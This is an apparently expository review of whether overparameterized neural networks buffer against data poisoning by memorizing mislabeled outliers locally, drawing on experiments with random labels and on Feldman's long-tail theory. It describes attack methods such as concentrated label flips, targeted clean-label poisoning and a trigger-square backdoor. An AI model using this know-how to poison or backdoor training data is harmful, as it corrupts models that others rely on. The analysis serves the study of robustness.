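# Memorization of outliers as a buffer against data poisoning in large neural networks

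## The claim that large networks absorb poisoned points

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to "dog" or "fish". In machine learning, developers collect a training set of example inputs labeled with their classes, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters (the numbers inside it) until its predictions agree with the labels. The trained classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes.

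Anyone who can write to the training set can therefore move the boundary. A poisoned point is a training example that an attacker added or altered to harm the trained model. The simplest kind is a label flip, in which the attacker replaces an example's correct label with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged.

Surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) sort attacks by their purpose. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, while a targeted attack aims to change predictions on one or a few chosen inputs and leave the rest unchanged. A backdoor attack adds a pattern, such as a bright sticker, to some training examples so that the model later assigns the attacker's chosen class to any input with that pattern. Indiscriminate poisoning is the hardest for the attacker because it has to change predictions on a large share of all inputs. In *Stronger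 Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) ask how someone who controls 1% of the training data could raise the test error by 10%.

Early attempts to poison deep neural networks mostly failed. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) computed poisoned images of handwritten digits and used 10 of them against models trained on 1,000 images. A network with more than 450,000 parameters made only slightly more errors afterwards, while the error rate of logistic regression, a much smaller model that can only separate classes with flat boundaries, rose from 2% to 4.3%. They wrote that deep networks "seem to be more resilient", and were right to be cautious, because this was a proof of concept on three digits. Flipping ten labels at random also raised logistic regression's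 error rate only from 2% to 2.1%, so that amount of untargeted poison hardly hurt the small model either.

The usual explanation for this resilience is spare capacity. An overparameterized network has enough adjustable parameters to fit any labeling of its training set. Fitting every training example, including mislabeled ones, is called interpolation. Statisticians long regarded it as a fault, but the argument examined here is that it protects the network against poisoned data.

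### The argument in four steps

1. The network can fit any labels, so it can fit the poisoned points without giving up clean ones.
2. Training still finds the pattern that the clean majority shares.
3. Where an isolated wrong label contradicts that pattern, the network fits it with an exception that holds only near that point.
4. Few test inputs fall there, so clean test error (the error rate on fresh, correctly labeled inputs) barely rises.

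The first step is the easiest to check, by training a network on data with some labels randomly shuffled and seeing whether it fits them. Overparameterized deep networks do, with high or even perfect training accuracy, as *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) notes. But a network that memorized its training set and guessed on all other inputs would also pass this test.

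Testing the second step requires measuring accuracy on clean test inputs after training on partly wrong labels. The order of learning is also useful evidence, since the explanation is more natural if networks learn the shared pattern first and the exceptions later. That order does not always hold. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that small networks fitted the noisy labels before the clean ones when every update used the whole training set, both on an arithmetic task and on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. This complicates the second step but does not refute it, because most practical training uses small batches and the finding concerns the early epochs, not the final model.

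The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is also the hardest to observe. The direct test would be to train one network with the wrong label and one without, then map the inputs on which the two disagree. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, and people interpret it differently. *Reason to Rote* (2025) calls the memorization of noisy labels "benign" because it does not significantly impair predictions on clean, unseen inputs. *On the Dynamics & Transferability* describes test accuracy that deteriorates as the network goes on to fit the corrupted labels. Both rely on the same 2017 experiments, so the disagreement is probably one of degree, depending on how many labels are wrong and how large a loss counts as significant. Overall accuracy can also hide local damage altogether. *Forget Me Not* (2025) documents image classifiers that start to misclassify test images they had earlier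 classified correctly, in limited regions of the network's internal feature space, while total test accuracy is still rising.

The fourth step concerns the data and the attacker more than the network. Its evidence is a count of the test inputs whose predictions change, and it covers only inputs that no one has deliberately altered. Someone who can move an input slightly toward the nearest memorized exception may be able to change its prediction. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that, with enough noisy training data, every interpolating classifier is vulnerable to small deliberate changes to its inputs, and this can be true even when its test error is low.

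### Small models and large ones

A small model such as logistic regression cannot fit an isolated poisoned point without changing its predictions elsewhere. With two input features, its decision boundary is a straight line. If a point deep inside one class is given the other class's label, the model either doesn't fit that label or moves the line toward the point, which changes predictions along the line's whole length.

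Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, set out the alternative in detail for ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. In their simplest example, which involves predicting a number, all the points lie on the line y = x except one, at x = 0.4. A least-squares line through these data is off over the entire range, while a curve that passes through every point is off only around 0.4. They call the desirable kind of fit "spiked-smooth". They also draw four classifiers that fit the same twenty points perfectly but misclassify very different shares of the input space, so interpolation can keep an outlier's effect local but does not guarantee it.

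In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) randomly flipped 20% of the labels on 8,000 MNIST training images. Accuracy on 2,000 test images fell by 7.05 percentage points for logistic regression and by 0.75 for a random forest, which takes a vote among many deep decision trees. They did not test a neural network, so this supports the argument only by analogy.

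An experiment by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, suggests that the number of parameters alone does not determine whether a network absorbs a poisoned point. They took a large pretrained image network, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer to tell dogs from fish. The layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, enough to fit them all. One poisoned image still rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, and the targeted test image changed class in all 1,099 trials. With the lower layers frozen, training could only move a flat boundary. When the team retrained every layer of a different, smaller network, a single poisoned image left the boundary where it was, because the lower layers changed how they represented that image. For the claim that large networks absorb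 poisoned points to hold, "large" has to mean flexible enough to treat one point separately.

The same experiment also shows that the two-dimensional picture of a swinging line can mislead if taken too literally. Despite the 23-degree rotation, accuracy on the whole test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

### Three fates of a poisoned point

Clean test error can stay low after poisoning for different reasons, and the argument concerns only one of them, local memorization. A poisoned point is *memorized locally* when the model reproduces the wrong label at that point without changing its other predictions. This is the buffer in the strict sense. A poisoned point may instead be *outvoted*, meaning that the model never fits the wrong label and still predicts the correct class there. Outvoting is also harmless, but it doesn't require spare capacity, so a small model can do it.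 The poisoned point may also *generalize*, in which case the model gives other inputs the wrong label as well.

The standard definition of memorization helps distinguish these cases. A model has memorized a label if it predicts that label when trained on the example and is unlikely to when trained without it. An outvoted point fails the first condition. A point in a group of similar poisoned points tends to fail the second, because the others still train the model to give the same wrong answer when that point is removed. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor is an example of such a group. They stamped a small white square on some training images and relabeled them all as one class. The random forest that had been steady under random flips then put every stamped MNIST test image from the other classes into that class. Removing one of the hundreds of stamped training images would presumably have changed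 nothing.

A fit can meet the definition without being local, though. The single image in Shafahi and colleagues' dog-and-fish experiment meets both conditions, yet it changed how the network classified another image. Determining whether a fit is local also requires checking the network's predictions on other inputs.

The four steps are an argument about isolated poisons, which are poisoned points that share no label-relevant features with the other poisoned points and lie away from most test inputs. Coordinated poisons have effects on the model that add up, either because they share features or because the attacker designs them together.

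### A worked example with nearest neighbors

The nearest-neighbor rule illustrates this with numbers that can be worked out by hand. It gives a new input the label of the closest training point, and it interpolates the training data because each training point is its own nearest neighbor. Suppose there are 10,000 training points in two classes, separated well enough that every fresh input lies closest to a training point of its own class. Without poison, clean test error is zero.

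If an attacker flips 100 of the 10,000 labels at random, the rule misclassifies a fresh input exactly when its nearest neighbor is one of those 100. The attacker chose the labels without regard to location, so the chance of that is 100 in 10,000, and the expected clean test error is 1%. The shape of the classes and the number of input features don't affect this result.

Suppose the attacker instead adds 100 mislabeled points in empty space, where every test input has genuine training points closer to it. The rule fits all 100, but its predictions on test inputs don't depend on them, so clean test error stays at zero.

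A third attack uses all 100 flips on neighboring points in one class. The network then mislabels every input that falls among them. If the training points are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive, that region contains only about 1% of test inputs, so clean test error is about 1%, the same as for random flips. But the error rate is close to 100% for a user whose inputs all come from that region.

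Letting the three nearest neighbors vote changes the result in the first case but has little effect in the third. Under random flips, the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three neighbors are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or 0.03%.

| The attacker... | Clean test error, nearest neighbor | Clean test error, vote of three | Where nearest-neighbor errors fall |
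|---|---|---|---|
| flips 100 labels at random | about 1% | about 0.03% | scattered |
| adds 100 wrong points far from all test inputs | 0% | 0% | nowhere |
| flips 100 labels in one region | about 1% | about 1% | all in that region |

With one neighbor, the classifier memorizes the scattered flips, since deleting one almost always returns its location to the correct class. With three neighbors, correctly labeled points outvote most of them. A flip in the lost region does not meet the definition of memorization, because deleting it leaves another flipped point nearby.

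This also helps resolve an apparent contradiction in the literature. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, hold that poisoning with wrong labels depends on memorization, and cite evidence that accuracy falls in step with the share of mislabeled examples. The nearest-neighbor rule behaves this way, losing 1% of accuracy when 1% of labels are flipped, because it memorizes them. Whether memorization counts as a buffer depends on what it is compared with. It is about thirty times worse than outvoting in this example, but better than what happened to logistic regression in the 2017 digit experiment, where ten computed points for a thousand training images added 2.3 percentage points of error.

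The 1% figure is specific to the nearest-neighbor rule. Other interpolating rules can confine a wrong label to a much smaller region. Wyner and colleagues scattered 400 training points over a square in which one class was correct everywhere, and gave 80 of them the wrong label. The nearest-neighbor rule classified 79% of the square correctly, and a random forest classified 94% correctly. In 20 dimensions, with 1,000 wrong labels among 5,000, AdaBoost, which builds an ensemble of trees one after another, still fitted every wrong label, but after 1,000 rounds it misclassified only 8 of 10,000 fresh points. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) gives a geometric reason why higher dimension can help. Its example is a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, with a wrong label at one corner. The wrong label determines the prediction in 1/d of the volume under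 the nearest-neighbor rule, and in 1/2^d under linear interpolation between the corners. For d = 20, these fractions are a twentieth and roughly a millionth.

Experiments are needed to determine whether trained neural networks behave more like the first rule or the second, though there is now some theory. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network drawn at random from all parameter settings that fit n training examples, m of which have labels corrupted by an adversary. They prove that if some small network expresses the true rule, the random network agrees with that rule on most inputs when n is large enough, with an extra error term that grows with m/n. Their proof constructs a network that follows the true rule and adds a narrow spike at each corrupted point. This shows that a network can fit the corrupted labels locally, but the randomly drawn network may not do so, and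 nobody trains networks by random draw. The bound is also loose because it multiplies m/n by the network's width, so it gives no guarantee at a width of 100 with 1% of labels corrupted. The theorem also lets the adversary choose which labels to corrupt, so all 100 flips could be in a single region, where a bound on average error does little to limit the local error.

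## What training on random and partly random labels shows

The evidence that a large network can fit any labels goes back mostly to one simple test. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in a standard image dataset with a random class and trained ordinary networks on it without changing any settings. The new labels had nothing to do with the images, so a network could only get them right by memorizing them.

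Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They used smaller versions of two image networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The table gives their results without regularization, which means techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely.

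| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

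All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on test images. They also fitted the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranged from about 51% to 86%, so how well a network fits its training set is a poor guide to how well it classifies new images. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

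The partly random runs are closer to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image a random class with probability p and otherwise left its label alone. A random draw returns the correct class one time in ten, so the noise rate, the fraction of labels that are wrong, is 0.9p. Training error was zero at every level of p, while test error rose steadily toward 90%, the rate for guessing. They concluded that the networks learn whatever signal remains in the labels and fit the rest by brute force. That is close to the buffer argument, but the steady rise in test error suggests that fitting wrong labels hurts test accuracy. It is hard to tell how much from these runs, because raising p adds wrong labels and removes correct ones at the same time. At p = 0.5, 45% of the correct labels are gone, so the network would probably do somewhat worse even if the wrong ones had no effect.

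### Capacity without locality

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs with d features each. For their CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is about 102,000 weights. Every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

The construction is short:

1. Pick a direction a, which takes d weights, and project every input onto it, so that each input x becomes a single number a·x. Choose a so that no two training inputs get the same number, and sort them from left to right.
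2. Place a threshold b just to the left of each projected training point, which takes n weights. Hidden unit j outputs max(a·x − b_j, 0), so it stays at zero up to its threshold and rises steadily after it.
3. Choose the n output weights from left to right. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so its weight sets the output there. The second weight then corrects the output at the second point, and so on to the end.

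This network fits every label, but its fit is far from local. Suppose the projected points are evenly spaced, with each threshold halfway between two of them, and someone changes one label so that the output at that point has to move by δ. The output starts to change at the threshold before the point, and the change reaches δ at the point and 2δ at the next threshold. The next weight has to bring the change back to zero at the next training point, so the change reaches −2δ at the threshold after that. These swings continue at the same size up to the last training point. A single flipped label therefore changes the output for almost every input that projects to its right. Because the network uses only a·x, any image with the same projection as a mislabeled image also gets the same wrong output, however different it looks.

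Trained networks need not behave like this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. It establishes capacity, the first step of the buffer argument, without settling whether memorization is local. The fully random experiment doesn't settle this either, because when every label is random, there are no correct predictions on new images for a memorized exception to spoil.

Researchers still disagree about how surprising these results are. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that a simple polynomial can also fit noise and predict well, and that long-standing mathematical bounds describe such cases. One kind of bound gives a stronger guarantee for a model that was assigned more weight before anyone saw the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) interprets the random-label result as ruling out only explanations based on the network's architecture alone. It says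 a better explanation would have to use other factors, including norms, margins and the geometry of the data.

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) doubt that existing theory explains why networks that fit noisy labels can still predict well. Classical theory explains good predictions by showing that training error and test error must be close. That explanation can't apply here, because if even the best possible classifier disagrees with a fraction q of the noisy labels, a network with zero training error has an error of at least q on fresh noisy data, however much data it was trained on. The usual replacement is that training prefers simple solutions among all those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that which models count as simple depends on how one chooses to describe them, and that no theorem they know of robustly connects this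 kind of simplicity to good predictions. If they are right, the second step of the buffer argument, that training still finds the shared pattern, rests mainly on experiments.

### The order of learning

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) ran the best known of those experiments, reported in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomized. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the training set, then fell as they fitted the noise. The researchers also trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points. With true labels, the network tended to classify some images correctly every time and others incorrectly every time, as one would expect if it was using patterns that many images share. With random labels, images differed much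 less in how often the network classified them correctly.

*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for why networks learn from correct labels before they memorize random ones. In each training step, every example pushes the parameters a little, and the parameters move by the average push, called the gradient. For the weight that connects some feature to the class "cat", the part of the push that depends on labels is an average over all examples. Each image labeled "cat" contributes the amount by which its level of the feature is above or below average, and the other images contribute nothing. Real cats have features in common, so their contributions add up. If the "cat" labels are random, they land on images with more and with less of the feature, and the contributions roughly cancel. Early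 in training, the correct labels therefore have nearly all the influence on what the network learns. When Stephenson and colleagues shuffled half of the training labels, the networks assigned many of the mislabeled images to their true classes before memorizing the wrong labels.

Recent work mostly agrees that networks learn the general pattern before they memorize wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, describe this order as common when some labels are wrong. They trained a plain network of 669,706 parameters on MNIST with wrong labels at several rates, and measured how much its predictions revealed about the particular wrong labels. On the training images, this rose as the network fitted more of the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, which the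 network could not have memorized. *Reason to Rote* shows the same order directly in language models trained on addition. Given 3012 + 2473 with the wrong answer 7143, a model first learned to answer 5485, which it had never seen for that sum, and only later switched to 7143. By the end, it reproduced nearly all the training answers, both correct and wrong, and was nearly perfect on new sums. This is one of the clearest reported cases of harmless memorization, although addition follows an exact rule and classifying photographs does not.

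The exception, described earlier, is that *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports the reversed order for whole-dataset updates. It attributes this to the fact that a single mislabeled example can produce a stronger push than a single clean one. Stephenson and colleagues also derived their cancellation result for whole-dataset updates, so the two results seem to conflict about the first epochs.

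Arpit and colleagues also came close to stating the buffer argument. On MNIST, the network with the best accuracy on held-out images was larger when the training data contained noise. They suggested that extra capacity lets a network fit noise "in a way that does not interfere with learning the real data". Their results only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, they found the same trend when they replaced images with noise, but no relationship between size and accuracy when they randomized labels, the case closest to label flipping. Accuracy also fell as the noise rate rose, and they wrote that the noise interferes "somewhat".

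They also measured how often a change too small for a person to notice could alter the network's prediction on a held-out image. This became much more common as the network shifted from fitting real data to fitting noise. So memorizing wrong labels brought the decision boundary closer to ordinary images, including many that the network still classified correctly.

### What survives memorization

A network that has memorized wrong labels often still retains the shared pattern. Stephenson and colleagues trained a 16-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, until it had fitted a training set with half its labels shuffled. The early layers still grouped the mislabeled images by true class, and only the last few layers regrouped them by their assigned labels. When the team reset a single late layer to its weights from an earlier epoch, the network recovered more than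 90% of the best test accuracy it had reached during training. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines whether test images can be classified correctly from the internal layers of a network that has memorized corrupted labels. Baygorrea and Gomes summarize work of this kind as showing that those layers can retain the necessary information.

In the most extreme case, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* trained networks on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Networks that learn this rule represent numbers as waves of particular frequencies. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit brought test accuracy close to 100%, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Removing the units that contributed least helped much less, because the rule and the memorized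 answers were spread over the same units.

This result supports the second step of the buffer argument, because the network learned the rule from data that was mostly wrong. It counts against the third, because the network needed filtering to answer new sums correctly. Filtering would have been unnecessary if each memorized answer had affected only its own sum, so at that noise rate the memorized answers clearly affected other sums too.

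Training on entirely random labels also changes a network in ways that carry over to new data. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a simplified distribution of inputs, the first layer's weights line up with the directions in which the inputs vary most, and it reports the same alignment for real images. In one experiment, a network trained on 20,000 randomly labeled images and then on 25,000 fresh ones. It often learned the second set faster than a new network. With other settings it learned more slowly, because many units in the later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding to new images. When the second set had true labels, final test accuracy was lower than a new network's, whether learning had been faster or slower.

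That fits with *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), which reports that the features a network learns from random labels are less informative than random features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the weights of the inner layers come to rely on a small number of independent directions when the labels are true, and on many more when they are random.

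Memorizing a whole dataset of random labels changes much of the network, but memorizing a few wrong labels may not. These experiments used noise rates of 50% to 100%, while an attacker may control about 1% of the data. The buffer argument is most plausible at such low rates.

### Whether regularization prevents memorization

Even if networks fit noise last, regularization does not always stop them from fitting it. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network still fitted 87.81% of the random labels with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and 91.18% when they added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. But their small AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, even though the same technique slightly improved its test accuracy on true labels. Arpit and colleagues compared several techniques and found that dropout did most to slow the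 fitting of random labels without hurting accuracy on real data. The two papers are compatible, since a technique can slow memorization considerably without preventing it.

*To grok or not to grok* (2023) reports that a network trained without regularization on wrap-around addition memorized the corrupted answers and still got new sums right. With some regularization, it memorized only some of them and gave the true answer for the rest, and with more it often memorized none. In the terms used earlier, regularization moved the wrong labels from memorized to outvoted. At very high noise rates, the network memorized everything and got new sums wrong. Regularization can't be relied on to prevent memorization elsewhere, since *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) reports that networks trained with 80% label noise still memorized labels under both dropout and weight decay.

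### A hundred random labels for every clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added randomly labeled ones. With 100 random labels for every clean label on MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network (the standard type for images) still classified 91% of test images correctly. With 10 per clean label on CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85%. With 5 per clean label on ImageNet, an 18-layer network reached 70%, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among its five best guesses. Larger networks were generally more accurate despite the noise. On MNIST at the highest noise level, a model with no hidden layers reached only 40%.

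Memorization, and therefore the buffer, can't explain most of that robustness. Rolnick and colleagues made the noisy examples by repeatedly copying the same training images and giving each copy a random label. At the highest MNIST setting, one picture of a 7 appeared 101 times, with about ten copies under each digit and one extra under "7". A classifier gives the same answer to identical images, so it can fit only the copies labeled with that answer. If it answers "7", it fits about 11 of the 101 labels and leaves the other 90 unfitted, no matter how many parameters it has.

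The network was protected because the random labels cancelled out over many pictures. Among the 101 copies of a single picture, the correct label outnumbers each wrong label by one on average, which is less than the chance variation of about three. But MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images of each digit, and over all of them the correct label leads by about 6,000, with a chance variation of a few hundred. A network that learns what sevens have in common can pick up that lead. Ideally, it would give every picture of a 7 a probability of 11/101, or 10.9%, of being a 7 and 9.9% of being each other digit. Its best guess would then still be correct, but with hardly any confidence.

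Rolnick and colleagues gave much the same explanation in terms of training steps. Within a batch, the group of examples used for one update, the effects of random labels roughly cancel, while the effects of the small surplus of correct labels add up. If that is right, larger batches should help, and they did. When the team simulated an infinitely large batch by including the average effect of the noise in the training objective, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

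One of their comparisons does leave room for memorization. They took 2,500 clean MNIST labels and added noisy labels either to those same 2,500 images or to other MNIST images, each used once. MNIST has enough other images for only 23 noisy labels per clean label, but up to that limit a network with enough capacity could have fitted every label in the second version. That was impossible in the first version, where the same image had conflicting labels. Test accuracy was essentially identical, so the opportunity to memorize seems to have made little difference. The network may have memorized the noisy images without losing test accuracy, or the correct labels may have outweighed the noisy ones, as before. Training accuracy would distinguish these explanations, but the comparison covers only test accuracy.

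Keeping the clean examples fixed also separates the effect of losing correct labels from the effect of adding wrong ones, which were mixed together in the partly random runs on CIFAR-10. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. This suggests that an attacker who flips existing labels would do more harm than one who adds the same number of randomly labeled points, because each flip also removes a correct example.

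Wrong labels cancel out only if they differ from one another. In another MNIST experiment, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong class more and more common for each digit. Accuracy stayed high until that class was nearly as common as the correct one. Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST training image a class chosen at random from the nine wrong ones. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Labels that are always wrong still carry information about the image, so the network learned to recognize each digit and avoid its correct label, and this generalized to the test images. When Baygorrea and Gomes drew labels from all ten classes instead, accuracy was 10.1%.

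These experiments mostly show correct labels outvoting wrong ones, and support the buffer argument only indirectly. The protection they show depends on the noise being random everywhere, since wrong labels concentrated in one region can outvote the correct ones there. Rolnick and colleagues state that they studied noise that no adversary had designed.

### Where the mislabeled images come from

A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to the buffer. Rolnick and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and added images from three sources. Some came from CIFAR-10 itself, others came from CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other kinds of things, and the rest were white noise, meaning random pixels with the same average and spread as real photographs. They gave each added image a label chosen uniformly at random from the ten CIFAR-10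 classes.

Mislabeled CIFAR-10 images reduced accuracy the most. Images from CIFAR-100 reduced it about half as much across noise levels, and white-noise images did not noticeably reduce it at any level.

The labels were equally random in all three cases, so a simple count of votes can't explain the difference. The cases differed in how closely the mislabeled inputs resembled the test images. Training on a mislabeled photograph of a cat affects features that the network needs for other cats, whereas training on a mislabeled square of random pixels mostly doesn't. This matches the prediction in the third and fourth steps of the argument that a wrong label has little effect if its input is far from anything the model will have to classify. The white-noise images are close to a pure case of isolated poisons, because they share no label-relevant features with the test images or with each other.

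Some of the extra damage from the mislabeled CIFAR-10 images could have occurred because they were copies of training images, so the same picture appeared with conflicting labels. The images from the other two sources did not create this conflict. However, the MNIST comparison suggests that reusing images matters little.

The experiment also does not show whether the network memorized the white-noise images or never fitted them. Memorization is plausible, because Zhang and colleagues found that networks can fit random labels on images made of random pixels, and that they start to do so sooner than on real photographs. They suggested that this is because random images lie farther apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

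## Rare examples, outliers and why networks memorize both

The white-noise images in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment did no noticeable damage, probably because no test image resembled them. Most odd examples in a real dataset are less unusual than white noise. A bird photographed from behind through leaves looks unlike most birds, but a few test images may look like it, and a network that memorizes its label may classify those better. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) builds on this observation to explain why accurate learners memorize odd examples, including some with wrong labels. Its theory also makes it possible to estimate how much harm each wrong label does.

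### The memorization score

Feldman turns the definition of memorization used so far into a number. Training is partly random, so the same training set S can produce different models. For an example with input x and label y, the score compares how often those models predict y with and without the example:

score = Pr[model trained on S predicts y for x] − Pr[model trained on S without (x, y) predicts y for x]

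An ordinary, correctly labeled photograph of a cat might have a memorization score of 0.02, because 99% of models trained with it classify it as "cat" and 97% of models trained without it do too. If an attacker relabels it "truck", its score might be 0.94, because 95% of models trained with the flipped example classify it as "truck" and 1% of those trained without it do. These figures are invented but plausible.

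The score alone doesn't show whether a label is correct. A correctly labeled photo of a hairless cat from above might score 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, because the network can't learn much about it from the other training images. A flipped label that the network never fits scores about zero.

Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score exceeds some constant such as 0.5. He also shows that the average score over a training set is, in expectation, almost exactly the gap between training and test accuracy. By this estimate, Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network, trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, has an average score of about 0.14.

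The score can miss memorized examples that resemble one another, such as the stamped images in Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* and propose an alternative measure. They give every training image an extra random label and test how well a small added layer can predict it from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between the two measures was 0.08, so papers that report "memorization" may be measuring quite different things.

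### A long tail of small groups

Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs, such as photographs of one bird species in flight. The mixture is "long-tailed", meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of all inputs. A training set of n examples will therefore contain many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation.

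In the simplest version of the model, all inputs in a subpopulation have the same label, and the learner often can't predict that label without seeing an example. The frequency of each subpopulation is also unknown. Misclassifying a singleton's subpopulation adds 1/n to the test error if the subpopulation has frequency 1/n, but a negligible amount if it is a thousand times rarer.

The learner can still calculate an average. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once in n random draws with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). By Bayes' rule, the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once is

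τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where E averages over the possible frequencies. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model does not fit.

The lowest achievable error is what the best possible learner would reach with the same limited data, and it can be well above zero.

Feldman's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons. A model that misclassified every singleton's subpopulation would lose 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or about 8 percentage points of accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the singletons still guesses right one time in ten, which reduces the loss to his figure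 of about 7 points. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because many test inputs come from subpopulations with no training examples.

The result depends on enough subpopulations having frequencies near 1/n. Feldman also proves that if every subpopulation were either much more common or much rarer than that, a model that didn't fit the singletons would have almost no extra generalization error, however many singletons there were.

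### Useful rarities and useless outliers

Fitting most singletons in the Zipf example brings little benefit. By Feldman's formula, about 11% of singletons come from subpopulations with a frequency above 1/n, and these account for about 40% of the benefit of fitting singletons. Another 37% come from subpopulations with a frequency below 0.2/n and account for only about 11% of the benefit. A learner that could identify the useful singletons could skip many of the others and lose little of the benefit. But each singleton has appeared exactly once, so the learner can't identify the useful ones from the data and has to fit all of them or lose the benefit.

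The same reasoning applies to labels that may be wrong. A singleton has no similar training examples to check its label against. Feldman shows that not fitting it adds τ₁ times a margin to the expected error, where the margin is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose an attacker has flipped the labels of 1,500 of the 8,500 singletons. The other 82% are still labeled correctly, so even a learner that knew about the attack, but not which labels were false, would do best to fit every singleton. Any learner in this position, not just a neural network, must therefore accept some poison to be accurate on rare inputs.

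How far this carries over to real data is debatable, because Feldman's simplest learner has access only to counts and labels, whereas a photograph has content, which lets a person see that a cat labeled "truck" is a mistake. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that current research groups valid but atypical examples with noisy and mislabeled ones. They cite diagnostics that might separate the two, such as whether several independently trained models agree on an example. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines the tail by content, specifically how unusual an example's details are, and treats memorizing those details as the only way to recognize such an example.

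*SoK*, a survey of memorization research by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), distinguishes useful from useless tail examples by their influence. Both kinds strongly affect the model's predictions on themselves, but only the useful ones clearly improve a prediction on some test input. The learner can't use this distinction during training because it shows only at test time. The distinction also leaves open whether a mislabeled example that improves no test prediction leaves them all unchanged, as the buffer argument requires, or makes some of them worse.

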